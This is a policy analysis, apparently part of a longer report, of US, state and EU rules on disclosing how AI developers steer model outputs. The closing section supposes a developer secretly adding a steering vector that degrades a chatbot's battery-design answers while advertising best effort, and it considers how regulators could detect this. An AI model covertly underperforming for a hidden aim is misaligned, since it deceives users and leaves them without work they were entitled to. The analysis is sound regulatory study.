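The FTC wrote the statement because a December 2025 executive order from President Trump directed it to say when the ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs" (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The order mainly targeted Colorado, which had passed a law against discrimination by AI systems.

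The FTC believes such a state law may push a company to alter accurate results so that they don't disadvantage a protected group. According to a passage reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), this may be deceptive even when the company is trying to comply with state law. The FTC also says that federal law overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers.

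Colorado replaced its original law in May 2026, and the new one takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), a joint filing by three civil liberties groups, describes the new law, which covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers must give specified documentation to the businesses that use the tools, and those businesses must notify the people affected. The law excludes systems not intended for such uses, so the maker of a general chatbot would not have to reveal its prompt. When someone sues under existing discrimination law, the new law divides liability between developers and the businesses that use their tools.

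Colorado's rules do not seem to require anyone to deceive. A vendor that adjusts a credit model to bring two groups' approval rates closer together can tell the bank that buys it what it did and why. The vendor then satisfies the FTC, which accepts in its own statement that disclosure changes what customers expect, and it breaks no Colorado rule. Sayyed (2026) argues more generally in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that deception is a mismatch between what a company says and what it does, so a company that can obey the state and describe its product honestly faces no conflict.

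### Objections to the FTC's statement

The three civil liberties groups want the FTC to withdraw the statement, mainly on constitutional grounds. They argue that choosing what a model learns and how it answers is editorial judgment, which the First Amendment protects just as it protects a newspaper's choice of stories. In their analogy, hardly anyone would accept it as consumer protection if the FTC announced that newspapers have promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its coverage or carry a prominent disclaimer.

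The comparison works better for contested questions, where "accuracy" would mean whatever the current commission thinks it means, than for a hidden commercial preference. The groups concede that ordinary deception law may apply if a company says its product does one thing and secretly designs it to do another. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI companies have promised anything definite. The FTC infers a single promise for the whole industry from slogans. The groups reply that Grok's "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic's "safe, accurate, and secure" are different promises, and that customers choose between them.

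They also object to the disclaimer. American courts generally let the government compel businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, but a statement that a company has put ideology ahead of accuracy is neither. The groups suggest that a law requiring model cards or system prompts would have a better chance in court, because a prompt already exists and publishing it doesn't commit the company to an opinion. The distinction is useful, but prompts are only one kind of intervention.

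Finally, the groups worry about selective enforcement. A vague threat can change how companies behave even if no case reaches a court. The groups point out that the FTC has taken no action over Grok's "white genocide" and "MechaHitler" episodes, which closely fit the agency's theory, while the administration has repeatedly attacked Anthropic as left-wing.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has more sympathy for the FTC's aims. In *Comments of the R Street Institute*, Purnell and Thierer (2026) agree that a patchwork of state AI laws harms American companies, and that Colorado went too far. But they say the FTC is repeating Colorado's mistake. To enforce its theory, the agency would have to decide whether each company's stated ideology matched its code and its model's answers. They ask whether video game makers would have to declare their politics too. They warn that future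 administrations would use the same power against views those administrations disliked.

This objection would also rule out comparisons the FTC already makes between companies' claims and their products. For example, it acted against a company that exaggerated the accuracy of its AI-text detector. If a developer said that no advertiser influences its model's answers, investigators could check contracts and internal records without judging anyone's politics. Purnell and Thierer's objection is stronger for claims about ideology, because there is no agreed way to measure neutrality. They also say most models already carry disclosure statements, but users can't tell from a warning that a model can make mistakes whether its developer caused some of them deliberately.

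Sayyed, a former FTC official, accepts the core of the theory but would narrow it. He thinks consumers deserve to know when a system pursues aims materially different from those they expect, but he objects that the FTC has assumed those expectations instead of proving them. People who accept 90% of answers unchecked are relying on the system, but they may well expect it to balance accuracy against safety, law and tone. He also finds the exemptions unprincipled, because a user whose work suffers from an undisclosed cybersecurity limit has been steered away from her objective just as much as one whose answer reflects a hidden concern for equity. Sayyed would hold a company liable only if there is evidence that users had a specific expectation and the system departed from it materially, whatever the hidden aim. His test is close to the combined criterion for disclosure proposed earlier, and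 it is fairer than a rule that covers only one side's politics.

### The autumn investigation

The FTC has meanwhile begun using its existing powers. On October 14, 2026, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover documents on security incidents and safeguarding practices, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On October 26, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies had received such demands, and that Anthropic told investors the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

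The investigation grew out of incidents in which AI agents entered websites and government systems, and press accounts don't suggest that hidden steering prompted it. But a request for safeguarding practices and marketing materials could reveal what a company told its customers and what it did to their answers, which are the two parts of a deception case. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported on November 4 that the FTC had announced no formal action against either company. Any documents go to the agency, and the public may never see them.

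### Selling to the US government

The federal government can also ask for disclosure as a customer. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against what he called "woke AI" in federal agencies. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

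The second exception lets vendors comply by being transparent about ideological judgments. Under the order, they may do this by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents, so a vendor does not have to disclose its prompt if other documents are enough. The order also directs the budget office to avoid requiring model weights where practicable.

The Office of Management and Budget turned the order into purchasing guidance in December 2025. At a minimum, an agency must obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, material that helps staff use the product, and a way for staff to report bad answers. An agency that needs more can ask about training after the initial stage, including fine-tuning, and about system-level instructions, content filters and tests for bias, but the guidance doesn't require it to ask. The vendor's responses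 go to the agency, and the guidance gives members of the public no right to see them, even if they use the same model.

These rules are probably easier to defend in court than the FTC's statement. Even the civil liberties groups accept that the government may generally choose what speech it buys. In practice, though, the vendor likely knows much more than the official about its model's biases.

### California and New York

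California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly addresses catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

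Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks. When they release a new model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, they must also publish a report that lists the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, and summarizes their risk assessments. The report may be part of a system card. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

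SB 53 does not require developers to disclose the text of a system prompt, the reward signals used in fine-tuning or the rules of a classifier. A developer would have to describe a biology filter in general terms if its framework relied on one, but the developer may remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This rule is sensible, and better than the terms OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer can be penalized for making them in its published framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

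New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's SB 53 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act barely covers everyday interventions. Neither law would cover a rule that kept a chatbot from mentioning regulators or made it favour one brand, though such a rule would affect many more people than a biology filter.

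### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires more detail, but most of it doesn't have to be made public. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

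| Document | Recipient | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Training methods, main design choices, and what the model is designed to optimise for |
| Information for business customers | Companies that build the model into their own products | The model's capabilities and limitations |
| Summary of training content | The public | The main sources of training data |
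| Safety report under the Code, for the most capable models | The AI Office | Intended behaviour, topics to refuse, system prompt and safety measures |

Each item in the Code's Model Documentation Form is marked for the AI Office, national authorities or business customers. The form is not meant for the public, although the Code encourages companies to consider publishing some of it. In the entry on training, a company describes the main stages, the methods and the reasons for key choices. It could probably complete this entry by stating that it trained the model on human preferences to make it helpful, which would reveal no more than the weak sample answer in Stanford's transparency index.

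Signatories disclose the most about steering in the safety report. The report covers models that may pose large-scale risks, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one of them. Signatories describe the principles a model should follow and how it ranks conflicting instructions, and they provide its system prompt. The AI Office may therefore hold the prompts that OpenAI and Google keep from their users. The Code calls for a public summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks, and companies can leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or expose commercial secrets.

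The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The Commission's access resembles the auditor access described earlier, except that the Commission doesn't need the company's permission.

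### One hidden steering vector

Suppose a large American developer has invested in a battery company. The developer secretly adds a steering vector that makes its chatbot worse at helping people design lithium batteries. It advertises the chatbot as giving the best answer it can and sells access to businesses in the United States and Europe.

| Law | Would the developer have to disclose the vector? | To whom |
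|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, on the proposed reading | Probably, at least its existence and aim | Consumers |
| Federal purchasing rules | Perhaps, if an agency asked the right question | The agency |
| Colorado's law | No, because designing batteries is not a covered decision | Nobody |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Probably not, because no catastrophe is at stake | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Probably, as a limitation of the model | Business customers |
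| EU Code of Practice | Probably not in the safety report, because the vector isn't a safety measure | Nobody |

This would be the FTC's easiest case, because the developer made a promise and secretly pursued another aim, an engineer would certainly want to know about it, and the agency would not need to decide any political question. But if the vector weakened answers about hacking to prevent attacks, the proposed cybersecurity exemption would probably protect the developer, even though a security researcher could lose just as many days of work.

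In Europe, a company that builds an engineering assistant on the model has the best claim to disclosure. The Act entitles it to enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, and a deliberate weakness in one subject is plainly relevant. This duty doesn't cover the battery designer who uses the chatbot directly. She might rely on older EU consumer law, which bans traders from omitting material information that an average consumer needs for a buying decision, but that law protects her only when she acts outside her trade.

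The method also affects how clearly the disclosure rules apply. The EU's technical documentation has to explain what the training was for, so it would cover the same weakness more clearly if the developer had produced it through fine-tuning rather than with a vector added while the model runs. A vendor could also give a federal agency its complete system prompt without revealing the vector.

If the topic were biological weapons, the developer would have to account for the safeguard in its California framework and its EU safety report, but it could leave the method out of the public versions. None of these laws would clearly require the developer to tell a vaccine researcher that the vector had weakened her answer.

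A developer willing to hide the steering vector from customers might also leave it out of its documents. The European Commission's power to test models could help, since it includes access through the API or to the source code. If the Commission's experts could set the steering strength to zero, they could compare the model with and without steering, which outsiders could not do for Fable 5. They would first need a reason to suspect steering on the topic of batteries, which would most likely come from an employee.
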